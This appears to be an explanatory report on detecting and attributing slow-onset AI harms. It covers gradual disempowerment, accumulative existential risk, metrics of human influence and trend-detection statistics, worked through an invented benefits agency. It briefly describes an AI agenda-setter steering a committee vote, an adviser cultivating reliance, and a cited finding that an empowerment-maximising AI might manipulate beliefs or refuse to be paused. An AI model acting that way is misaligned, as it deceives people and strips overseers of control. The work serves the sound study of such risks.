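# Identifying and attributing AI harms that build up slowly

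## What slow-onset AI harms are and what it means to attribute them

A slow-onset harm builds up, or first appears, long after its causes began, and no single event marks it. The term comes from disaster management. The Platform on Disaster Displacement's *Key definitions* distinguishes gradual hazards, such as droughts, desertification and sea-level rise, from sudden ones, such as earthquakes and hurricanes. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, points out that the impact of gradual events is hard to assess because they have no clear start or end. Some harms from artificial intelligence may develop in the same way. Officials may rely on an AI system until they can no longer check its work. A choice engineers make while training a model may show up in its behaviour years later. People may lose influence over an economy or a state in steps so small that nobody objects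 to any of them.

Attributing a slow-onset harm means showing how much of it is due to a given cause. After a plane crash or a data leak, investigators start from the event and work backwards. A slow-onset harm has no such event, yet most existing rules on AI incidents are written for harms that do. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a 2026 study of when incidents should trigger an international response, finds that current frameworks assess incidents one at a time. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. The European Union's rules for banks and other financial firms, known as DORA, show that lawmakers can write such a provision, since they require firms to group related computer incidents that share a root cause. But the DORA provision works only if each incident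 is noticeable and somebody has already found the common cause, both of which are difficult with slow-onset harms.

### Accumulation, latency and drift

Three different processes can make a harm slow, and they leave different kinds of evidence behind.

The simplest is accumulation, in which many small effects add up. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, gives a political example in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. Each decision to delegate something to AI may make sense, but thousands or millions of them may leave no human really deciding anything. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a personal example, in which someone repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no content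 rule, yet over many sessions the replies keep confirming the same account, and alternatives become harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. They also warn against treating accumulation as a count of small failures. Repetition can make an answer more credible, details shared for separate tasks can reveal more once combined, and a later good reply can undo some of the damage. An investigator therefore needs the sequence of interactions as well as the total.

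Latency is the time between a cause and the moment its effect can be observed. The cause may be a single choice made on one day, and the effect may be large and sudden when it appears. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists "manifestation latency" among the factors that shape how harms develop, and allows for delays that span generations. The evidence decays long before a generation has passed, as staff leave, companies delete old model versions, and people forget which alternatives were considered.

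The third process is self-reinforcing drift. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one such loop, "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals expect AI to take over some task, so they spend less on training people to do it. People then get worse at the task, which makes handing it to AI more attractive. This complicates attribution because each effect becomes one of the causes of the next. How much the first decision contributed depends on when one assesses it, and on the later occasions when someone could have broken the loop and did not.

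Real cases will mix these processes, so they are better treated as features a harm can have than as separate categories. They also differ in what the affected person can notice. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms from chatbots, separates harms that arise in a single exchange from those that arise over several exchanges or over the long term, partly because the timescale affects whether the person can perceive the harm. Complaints and incident reports depend on someone noticing, so they will undercount harms that build up over the long term.

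### The gradual disempowerment argument

The most ambitious claim about slow-onset harm is that whole societies could undergo gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces their participation step by step. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone. Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, and their example of the coffee supply helps illustrate the first three.

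1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments are fairly well aligned with people, in the sense that they broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this. In a rich country anyone with money can reliably buy a cup of coffee, although the farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas who make that possible act mostly out of self-interest.
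2. Two things maintain the alignment. One is explicit human action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit: the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The coffee drinker has money to spend mainly because she can do work that others will pay for.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these supports weaken. Suppose AI does the work on the plantation, in the port and also in the coffee drinker's own office. Money then stops flowing mainly to workers, and her wishes carry less weight in what the economy produces.
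4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do, and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment spreads. A company with economic power can influence regulation, and favourable regulation brings it more economic power.
6. If the misalignment grows, especially in several systems at once, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme they could not secure their own survival.

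The argument depends mostly on the idea that institutions serve people because they rely on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP and that the share of GDP paid to labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. These figures show how much the economy depends on people now, but not that it serves people because of that dependence. The closest thing to direct evidence is an analogy with rentier states, whose governments live off oil or similar revenue and need their citizens' taxes less. Kulveit drew the same comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, where he said that such states tend to be authoritarian. The analogy is suggestive, but oil states differ from other states in many ways, and the general claim that institutions serve those they depend on needs to be tested separately.

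Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. The paper's cultural example is many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In politics, elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass and to draft those laws. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a wealthy economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they live under laws they cannot understand.

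The distinction matters for early detection because relative disempowerment could coincide with rising GDP, falling crime and better public services. The usual welfare indicators would then show improvement, so Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics of human influence.

This is an argued scenario, and nobody has observed gradual disempowerment at the scale of a society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hedge throughout their paper with "could" and "might". The title of the version in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning begins with *Position*, the conference's label for papers that argue for a view. In that version, too, they claim only that the dynamic could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of influence.

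Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario unlikely to unfold as described. He mainly objects that all the feedback in it runs in one direction: every loop reinforces the loss of influence and none counteracts it, so society slides towards catastrophe. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts, and he cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. The criticism is partly fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies with growing economic power would use it to shape policy and public opinion. That explains how resistance might fail, but neither they nor Jedlička, who works largely from historical analogy, estimate how often it would succeed. An investigator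 who finds a fall in human influence therefore cannot assume that it will continue. Finding no fall does not show that the mechanism is absent, because resistance may be holding it back.

Evidence about individual users does not settle the matter. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, links the disempowerment of particular people, which it calls situational disempowerment, to the societal scenario but treats the two as distinct. It also adds a stage that the larger argument covers only briefly. Before people compete with autonomous AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. During that stage, most decisions will still have a human's name on them, which will make it harder to tell how much the human decided.

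### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Gradual disempowerment is one kind of slow catastrophe. An existential risk is the possibility of an outcome that would kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one, a distinction that much of the later literature uses. The decisive hypothesis is that the danger from superintelligent AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a system whose goals conflict with human survival. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's capacity to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate.

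Kasirzadeh explains the accumulative path with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. An initial disturbance spreads through the connections between systems and grows as one failure overloads the next or as feedback loops magnify it. Past a critical threshold, another small shock can push the whole system into a different state. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights each weaken the defences against the others.

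Kasirzadeh's path differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe in a way that affects attribution. It ends in a collapse that can be dated. People will then blame the event that triggered the collapse, although the same event might have done little harm to a sturdier society. The slow-onset part is the weakening beforehand. Relative disempowerment need not involve a collapse, so there may never be an inquiry.

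Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, extend the decisive and accumulative labels to systemic risks, which arise from the way AI interacts with society rather than from one bad user or one faulty model. They add that responsibility for such risks becomes diffuse across many actors. That description is reasonable, but people can also use it as an excuse not to look for who is responsible, even though a small share of responsibility may still be possible to estimate.

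### Four questions about an invented agency

The steps of attribution are easier to see in a smaller case than in scenarios about civilisation, where there is so little to count. The case used here and all its numbers are invented.

A public benefits agency has 100 offices that decide appeals from people who were refused a benefit. Sixty offices adopt an AI system at the start of year 1, and the other forty adopt it at the start of year 5. The system drafts the decision on each appeal, and an official reviews the draft. The agency runs planted-error tests, in which it inserts known mistakes into the system's drafts and counts how many the reviewers catch. In offices without the system, it plants the same mistakes in drafts by human staff. At the start, reviewers everywhere catch 80% of the planted errors. At the end of year 4, the early adopters catch 60% and the offices still without AI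 catch 75%. At the end of year 6, the early adopters catch 50%, and every office uses the system.

No day in those six years stands out. Each real error that goes uncaught looks like an ordinary clerical mistake, but it may leave the person concerned without income for months. Anyone who wants to establish what went wrong must answer four questions.

The first step is detection, which means showing that a quantity has changed by more than its ordinary variation. The second is attribution in the strict sense, which means working out how much of the change is due to AI. Then the investigator has to find the decisions that led to it. In the invented agency, these might include the developer's choice to train the system to write in a confident tone, the director's choice to buy it, and an office manager's choice to halve the time for each review. Last, someone has to decide how much responsibility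 each party bears.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. The agency might be certain that its reviewers catch fewer errors but not know why. It might know that the AI system caused most of the decline but have no record of who approved the shorter reviews. Responsibility also involves more than causation. A manager whose decision did a great deal of damage may have been unable to foresee it, and a developer who contributed little to the harm may have kept quiet about a worrying test result.

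Attribution always requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual baseline, meaning what would have happened without the cause under study. Nobody can observe this baseline, so investigators have to estimate it. Past performance can be a misleading estimate. In the agency, the original 80% is probably too high a baseline, because reviewers in the offices without AI also got worse over the same four years. Attributing the whole fall from 80% to 60% to AI would therefore probably overstate its effect. Investigators also have to specify what "without the cause" means. The agency could have had no AI system, a better system, or the same system with more time for review. These are three different baselines, and they can lead to three different answers about the same fall.

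A confounder is something that influences both the exposure and the outcome, which can create a misleading association between them. Exposure here means how much, how long and in what form an office has used the system. Suppose offices with growing backlogs were the most eager to adopt it. Backlogs also make reviewers hurry, and hurried reviewers miss errors with or without AI. Scores at the early adopters would then have fallen faster than at other offices even if the system had not affected their reviewers. Equal scores at the start do not rule this out, because the backlogs could have grown afterwards.

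An apparent harm can also be a cause of AI use. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. The order of events does not establish which explanation is correct.

Finally, epidemiologists and courts distinguish general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular case. Smoking can cause lung cancer, but some people who never smoked get it too, so the general fact doesn't establish what caused a given smoker's cancer. Evidence about groups bears mainly on general causation, but a person who brings a complaint usually needs to show specific causation. Suppose an early-adopting office of the invented agency wrongly rejected a claimant's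 appeal in year 4 after a reviewer overlooked a mistake in the draft. Even if AI made reviewers worse on average, they were already missing one planted error in five before the system arrived, so they might have missed this mistake anyway.

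## Choosing a measure of lost human influence

The invented benefits agency records the share of planted errors its reviewers catch, which is a usable measure of what they can still do. Few institutions collect anything like it. They usually have figures on how much they use AI, but those are a poor substitute because people can lose control of the important part of a task by handing over very little, and can still control the result when AI does a great deal of the work.

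### What adoption figures leave out

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published two figures on its own adoption of Claude. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

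The 80% figure is the share of code written by Claude, which was in the low single digits before February 2025. The increase is good evidence that the work of Anthropic's engineers has changed, but the figure doesn't measure who decides what the software should do, how closely engineers read the code before they accept it, or whether they could repair it without Claude. Engineers' influence over the finished product could therefore have risen or fallen. An engineer who specifies a program carefully and rejects bad drafts may have more influence than one who used to type every line, but an engineer who accepts whatever passes the automatic tests has less.

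The 26% figure comes closer to measuring influence, because leading a piece of research involves choosing the next step. But Claude did this work under human supervision, and the figure doesn't show whether the supervisors would have noticed a bad choice or could have stopped it. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. To treat the rise since February as a loss of human influence, we would need people to rate a sample of the same work, and we would need to know who picked the research questions.

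The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics fail to separate empowering from disempowering uses of AI. It contrasts an artist who realises a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curating. A commenter adds the example of a piano, which lets a composer do things no human voice could. Boudreaux, the policy researcher, said in RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that AI has in many ways increased his agency, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. An adoption survey would count him as a heavy user and could not distinguish him from someone who no longer makes any decisions. The post suggests adding interviews and other social science to the adoption data, which would help but would make a cheap measure expensive.

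### Indicators for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics, but many of these don't distinguish helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence. They list this among the problems still to solve, and note that many of these social systems have no external reference point against which to measure alignment.

For the economy, the proposed measures are labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Statistical offices already publish the labour share. The other figures would require firms to record who really made each decision, and firms have little reason to do that honestly. The labour share can also mislead, since it could fall while people keep their influence through ownership or votes for redistribution,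 or hold steady while well-paid managers sign whatever an AI system recommends.

The cultural metrics include the proportion of widely consumed content that humans mainly create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems have become. Platforms hold much of the data. Measuring authorship can miss a loss of human influence, because humans may write every post on a social network while a ranking algorithm determines which ones anybody reads.

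Kulveit and colleagues suggest three measures for politics: the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security; and the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in changing outcomes. Complexity is easy to measure but a weak proxy for lost human influence, because legislatures wrote impenetrable laws long before AI, and an AI system could draft a short, clear law that no citizen wanted. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is a much more direct measure of influence. A researcher would assess it by comparing what voters asked for with what the government did. Even close agreement would be ambiguous, since a government can match public opinion by following it or by shaping it.

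### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive once any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are human.

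The paper describes three routes by which AI erodes human agency. Institutions can remove humans from decisions, give AI systems a say in them, or let AI systems shape which options humans see. A small committee can illustrate how the metrics respond to each route.

Suppose the invented agency has a committee that decides by majority vote how officials should review the AI system's drafts. Its members are the director, the agency's lawyer and a representative of claimants. They can choose long reviews of every draft, a second reader for every refusal, or spot checks on one draft in ten. At first, any two members can secure any of these options, whatever the third wants. The table compares this arrangement with three changes the agency might make.

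| Arrangement (invented) | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Who is in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three officials vote | 3 | 2 | Humans only |
| The director decides alone | 1 | 1 | One human |
| Two AI systems join as voting members | 10 | 3 | 1 coalition of humans only, 9 with at least one AI system |
| An AI system lists two of the three options and the officials vote | 3 | 3 | Two humans and the AI system in every coalition |

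With two AI systems as voting members, the three humans can still outvote them, but only if all three agree. One human can now win with the support of both systems. If the two systems are copies of the same model and always vote alike, any human they side with wins.

In the last row, the AI system has no vote, but it belongs to every decisive coalition. Two officials who want a second reader can no longer secure one, and neither can all three together, because the system may leave that option off the list.

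How much this matters depends on what the officials want. Suppose they rank the options as follows:

- The lawyer prefers long reviews, then a second reader, then spot checks.
- The claimants' representative prefers a second reader, then spot checks, then long reviews, which would keep people waiting.
- The director prefers spot checks, then long reviews, then a second reader, which would cost the most.

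In a vote between two options, long reviews beat a second reader, a second reader beats spot checks, and spot checks beat long reviews, each time by two votes to one. So the AI system determines the policy by choosing which pair to list, even if it has no goal of its own. If someone has told it to list the two cheapest options, which are long reviews and spot checks, the committee will choose spot checks, and the minutes will record a free vote by three humans.

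The same thing can happen without AI and in committees of other sizes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who cannot vote but can keep proposing alternatives to the current default. The setter gains dictatorial power when the voters' preferences are manipulable, meaning roughly that for any policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. The model makes the strong assumption that everyone's preferences are known. An agenda setter is also weaker when the voters broadly agree. If two of the three officials had ranked a second reader first, the AI system could have kept that option off the list but could not have obtained every possible outcome.

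This shows a limit of counting coalitions. The table shows what each group could secure regardless of what the others wanted, and by that standard the AI system has only a veto. But given these officials' actual preferences, it can choose the result. A rule on minimum human participation, which Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering for high-stakes decisions, could also fail to prevent this. For example, the arrangement in the last row would satisfy a rule requiring at least two humans in every decisive coalition.

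Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In social choice theory, *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes the same structure, in which the winning coalitions are exactly one group and every larger group containing it. If that group has only one member, that member is a dictator. The condition does not mention AI, so the human director who decides alone already meets it. A jury that must be unanimous also meets it, because its only minimal coalition is the whole jury. An investigator therefore has to check who is in the last coalition, as well as whether only one is left.

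The structure alone also doesn't make the loss irreversible, since a minister could restore the committee. In the interview, Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might be unable to recover control: the AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. These are empirical claims that need their own evidence, such as tests of whether an institution can return to human control.

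The data problem is worst for agenda control. Voting rules and membership lists are usually on file, but options that an AI system dropped before the meeting may leave no trace. An institution that wants to use this measure has to start keeping the full list of options now. Boudreaux also suggests tracking simpler trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate is the most tempting of these because software can log it automatically, but it is also the hardest to interpret, since it falls both when the system makes fewer mistakes and when people stop checking.

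### Power as the outcomes a person can reach

For a single person rather than a coalition, the formal literature usually defines power by the futures that the person's actions can bring about. In the most cautious version, situation A gives a person at least as much power as situation B if they can bring about in A every future they could bring about in B. This needs no assumption about what the person wants, but it often cannot rank two situations. For example, it cannot rank being wealthy but unable to leave the house against being poor but able to travel, because each situation offers options that the other lacks.

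Two well-known measures replace this partial ranking with a number. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. If a claimant can take four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes, her empowerment is two bits. If all four lead to the same refusal, it is zero. The measure doesn't account for whether the outcomes matter to her, so a claimant who can only choose among four fonts for her refusal letter also has an empowerment of two bits.

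POWER, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes goals into account by averaging how well someone could do across many possible goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) objects that the score depends on how one weights those goals, and that the measure confuses control with luck. Someone who would be richly rewarded whatever they did would score highly without being able to influence anything.

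All these measures need a list of possible actions, a list of outcomes, and the probabilities connecting them. Researchers can write these down for a simulated world but can hardly do so for a government ministry. The measures also leave out whether people understand what their actions do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a person given a remote control for the universe, with no explanation of the buttons, is not very empowered.

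A measure that is useful for monitoring can be a bad target for an AI system to optimize. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies an AI system that tries to increase a metric of total human power. It finds that this objective creates many desirable incentives, but that the system might also manipulate people's beliefs or occasionally refuse to be paused. The paper does not examine people's ability to influence what others can achieve, which is a large part of political influence.

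### The advice-channel index

Oberman's own measure applies to a person who receives advice from an AI system that cannot act directly. In his example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. The share of the driver's behaviour that follows the advice, which Oberman calls the influence coefficient, has grown, although the driver's goals have not changed.

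In his model, only some messages build reliance. Each of these closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the current coefficient and total compliance, and disuse lowers the coefficient. If the fraction is a tenth and there is no disuse, the coefficient rises from 0 to 10%, then to 19%, and passes 50% after seven such messages.

The disempowerment index is the value the person could have secured at the outset without the AI system, minus the value they can expect to get from now on with it. Both use the person's original goals. Oberman shows that the index splits into parts:

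disempowerment = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit

Displacement is the damage already done to the person's situation. If an office manager in the invented agency followed AI advice to let her most experienced reviewers go, she is in a worse position even if she ignores all AI advice from now on. The lost guarantee is the difference between what she could secure alone from her present position and what she could secure if the adviser did its worst. The benevolence credit is how much better she does with the actual adviser than in that worst case.

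In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0, and alone would always choose the hard one. Suppose the influence coefficient has reached 0.4. An adviser who always recommends the easy task reduces the average value per round to 0.6, so the index is 0.4 per round. An adviser who always recommends the hard task leaves the average at 1. The lost guarantee is still 0.4, but the credit is also 0.4, so the index is zero.

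The model also shows why measuring once, at launch, is inadequate for a slow-onset harm. Building reliance loses the adviser a little approval now and gains it more later, so it benefits the adviser only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one numerical example, an adviser that maximises approval never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Certifying that the person starts out ignoring the advice puts no useful limit on the eventual loss. An enforced cap on the influence coefficient limits the lost guarantee, but it does not undo displacement, and small deviations can still add up. Over an effective horizon of ten steps, if 5% of behaviour is redirected at each step, the bound on the loss is half of everything the person could have gained.

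These results are about a model, and Oberman calls its equation for reliance a caricature. The equation assumes that a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. In reality, a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a better route, which would be a gain in power. The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants. To estimate the coefficient, the agency could have officials decide a random sample of appeals without the AI draft and see how often the decisions differ. Putting a value on those differences would be harder, because officials, claimants and taxpayers want different things.

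### Asking people and testing them

The easiest way to find out whether people have lost influence is to ask them. Interviews can reveal things that logs don't contain, such as whether an official feels free to disagree with the AI system in front of a manager. But Boudreaux warns that a loss of agency might feel like convenience or relief. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations, also counts inaccurate beliefs about reality as a form of disempowerment, and people can't report errors they don't know about. Self-report is therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring how much has changed.

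Asking people to predict the system's behaviour is a little more demanding. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests that people are less empowered when they are less able to predict important features of what a system does. An agency could ask an official to guess how the AI system will decide each appeal before opening its draft, then score the guesses. A low score would suggest that the official does not understand the system well enough to steer it, but a high score would not show that the official can change it.

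The planted-error test measures performance directly. The same post proposes it to detect "rubber-stamping", meaning approval without real review. In an agency that decides people's incomes, staff must intercept every planted error before it reaches a claimant. The agency should also plant drafts it has carefully confirmed to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%.

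Unlike the override rate, the catch rate distinguishes a reviewer who has stopped checking from one who has little to correct, because the tester knows how many errors there were. Its main weakness is that the tester chooses the errors. A commenter on the post notes that such tests will concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to specify, and will miss institutional reasons why oversight fails, such as fear of liability or slow responses to correctly identified problems. At the invented agency, reviewers might catch 60% of planted errors while managers act in time on only half of those reports. People would then correct only 30% of the errors, and the agency would have to follow each report to its end to find that out.

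The test can be adapted to agenda control, where there is no faulty draft to flag. Someone could delete a sensible option from the committee's shortlist and see whether any member asks for it.

### Whether willing delegation is a harm

All of these measures can register a loss even when everyone involved is content. An obvious objection is that nobody is harmed if people hand over a task willingly and the results are good.

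The invented agency can illustrate the strongest form of the objection. Suppose human staff used to make 10 errors in every 100 drafts, and reviewers caught 80% of them, so 2 remained. The AI system makes only 3 errors in every 100 drafts. By the end of year 6, reviewers at the early adopters catch only 50% of those, so 1.5 remain. Claimants are better off because fewer errors reach them, even though reviewers have become much worse at catching errors.

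The usual reply is that influence matters because it lets people correct later mistakes. Suppose the supplier updates the system in year 7 and its error rate rises to 10 in 100 drafts. Reviewers who catch half of the errors let 5 through, whereas reviewers with their old skills would have let through 2. On these invented numbers, delegation leaves claimants worse off on average than the original arrangement if more than one year in seven is that bad. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how often the system fails and how quickly someone fixes it. The reviewers who are supposed to notice a bad year are the same ones who now miss half of the errors. The agency could also keep both the AI system and human influence by paying to maintain its reviewers' skills, in which case only 0.6 errors in 100 drafts would survive in a normal year.

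Some people would go further and say the loss is a harm even if no bad year ever comes. Oberman's measure of guaranteed value follows the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, whether or not they ever do. In his example of the kind adviser, the results are perfect, but the person could not resist if the adviser stopped being kind. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the same issue by asking whether the human characters in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who live very well but have no power over the AI Minds, are empowered, or pets, or both.

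The republican argument is too broad if it is applied to every kind of dependence. Anyone who trusts a surgeon has also lost a guarantee against the worst that the surgeon could do, but few people would call that disempowerment. Such trust is tolerable because patients can refuse, find another surgeon, and rely on courts and professional bodies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue similarly about society as a whole in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, in their view, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

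That is a more useful test than willingness. The agency's staff may have welcomed the AI system, but a claimant who appeals to the agency did not choose it and cannot go elsewhere. The test is also a reason to record results and the ability to correct them separately. A single index that lets good results cancel a lost guarantee, as Oberman's does, will be zero in exactly the cases that people disagree about.

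### How the baseline changes the verdict

Any claim that people have lost influence also depends on whether one compares the present with the past or with what would have happened without AI. Suppose claimants in the invented agency may attach a personal statement to their appeal. Before the AI system arrived, officials read 30% of these statements in full. Now the system summarises every statement, and officials read the original in 10% of cases. Caseloads have also grown, and the best estimate is that without AI the same officials would now read 8%.

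Today's claimants have lost influence compared with past claimants, since the share fell from 30% to 10%. This baseline uses real records and matches what people remember. But it also attributes the effects of every other change to AI, and it can't show a loss for groups that never had any influence.

If the baseline is equal access without AI, meaning the same right to submit a statement to the same officials with the same caseload, claimants have gained slightly, from 8% to 10%. Attributing harm to AI requires this comparison, but over time it can understate the harm. If officials gradually lose the habit of reading statements because the summaries exist, their unaided performance falls and AI looks better by comparison. Oberman avoids this by holding the person's original abilities fixed, but he acknowledges that his index then leaves out the loss of skill through disuse. The agency would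 have to estimate how officials would perform if they had never used the system, rather than how they would perform if someone switched it off today.

A third possible baseline is a right to be heard. If every claimant is entitled to have a human read their statement, the agency now fails nine claimants in ten, up from seven in ten before it bought the system. This baseline counts failures toward people who were always treated badly, and it does not weaken as expectations fall. However, it cannot show how much of the failure is due to AI, and people may still disagree about whether reading a good summary counts as hearing someone.

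For the same office, the three baselines show a loss, a small gain and a long-standing wrong. The agency should write down which baseline it will use, and why, before it looks at the figures. Otherwise the system's supplier will quote the 8% and its critics will quote the 30%, and both figures will be accurate.

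## Telling a slow change from noise

Once the invented agency has chosen a measure and a baseline, it has to show that the measure has moved. At the early-adopting offices, the catch rate falls from 80% to 60% over four years, or 1.25 points a quarter if the fall is steady. Nobody could see a drop that small from one quarter to the next, because the scores would vary by more than 1.25 points even if the reviewers never changed.

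### How long the agency has to wait

To show that a slow change is real, an investigator needs a record from before the exposure began, an estimate of how much the figure normally varies, and a test for a trend or a sudden break. The investigator should also state the chance that the test would miss a real decline. Without that number, readers can't judge how much a finding of "no significant change" should reassure them.

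Suppose the agency plants 200 errors a quarter across the sixty offices. If reviewers catch each one with a probability of 80%, luck alone gives the quarterly score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. That is more than twice the quarterly decline. A trend test gets round this by fitting a straight line through all the quarters so far. If σ is the standard deviation of one quarter's score, then after n quarters the standard error of the line's slope, meaning the typical amount by which luck shifts it, is

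standard error = σ / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

If the agency uses a two-sided 5% test, it will wrongly report a rise or a fall in one case in twenty when nothing has changed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real decline (80% power), the true slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). After seven quarters the standard error is 0.53 points, so the decline is only 2.3 standard errors. After eight quarters the standard error is 0.44 points and the decline is large enough.

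| Planted errors per quarter (invented) | Standard deviation of one quarter's score | Quarters needed for 80% power | True catch rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | about 13 | 64% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | about 8 | 70% |
| 800 | 1.4 points | about 5 | 74% |

With 200 planted errors a quarter, the reviewers' catch rate drops 10 points before the agency can expect to detect the decline, and by then they miss 50% more errors than they did at the start. With 50 planted errors a quarter, the rate drops 16 points before the agency can expect to notice. Quadrupling the number of planted errors shortens the wait by less than half, because a trend becomes clearer mainly as time passes.

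These waits are slightly too short. Sampling variation grows as the catch rate approaches 50%, so the true power at those dates is nearer 75%. The formula also leaves out variation from holiday seasons, new staff and difficult batches of appeals, which is a bigger problem. Only the record from before adoption can show how much these matter. If they added as much variation as sampling does with 200 planted errors, the standard deviation would be 4 points and the wait would be ten quarters. Planting more errors could not then reduce the wait below eight quarters.

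A long earlier record can also shorten the wait. If it shows that the catch rate was stable at 80%, the agency knows the starting point and only has to estimate the slope from the new scores. The standard error of the slope becomes σ / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 6), and with 200 errors a quarter the agency needs five quarters instead of eight. The agency has to collect that record before it buys the system.

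A change-point test looks for a date at which the level or the trend breaks. It checks, for every possible date, whether separate lines before and after that date fit much better than a single line. This suits a sudden cause, such as an office manager's decision to halve the time for each review. The test needs a stricter threshold than a trend test because a break is more likely to appear by chance when every date is checked. Neither test identifies a cause, so the agency has to compare the early adopters with other offices to learn how much of the fall is due to AI.

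### When the yardstick moves

Both tests assume that the score measures the same thing throughout. Suppose the agency's reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. If two-thirds of the planted errors are obvious, they catch 80% overall. If a new tester reverses the proportions, they catch 70%, although nobody's skill has changed. This drop would look the same as two years of real decline. The agency can guard against this by keeping old sets of planted errors and using them alongside the new ones for a few quarters. Anyone who uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should likewise run each new version on old data.

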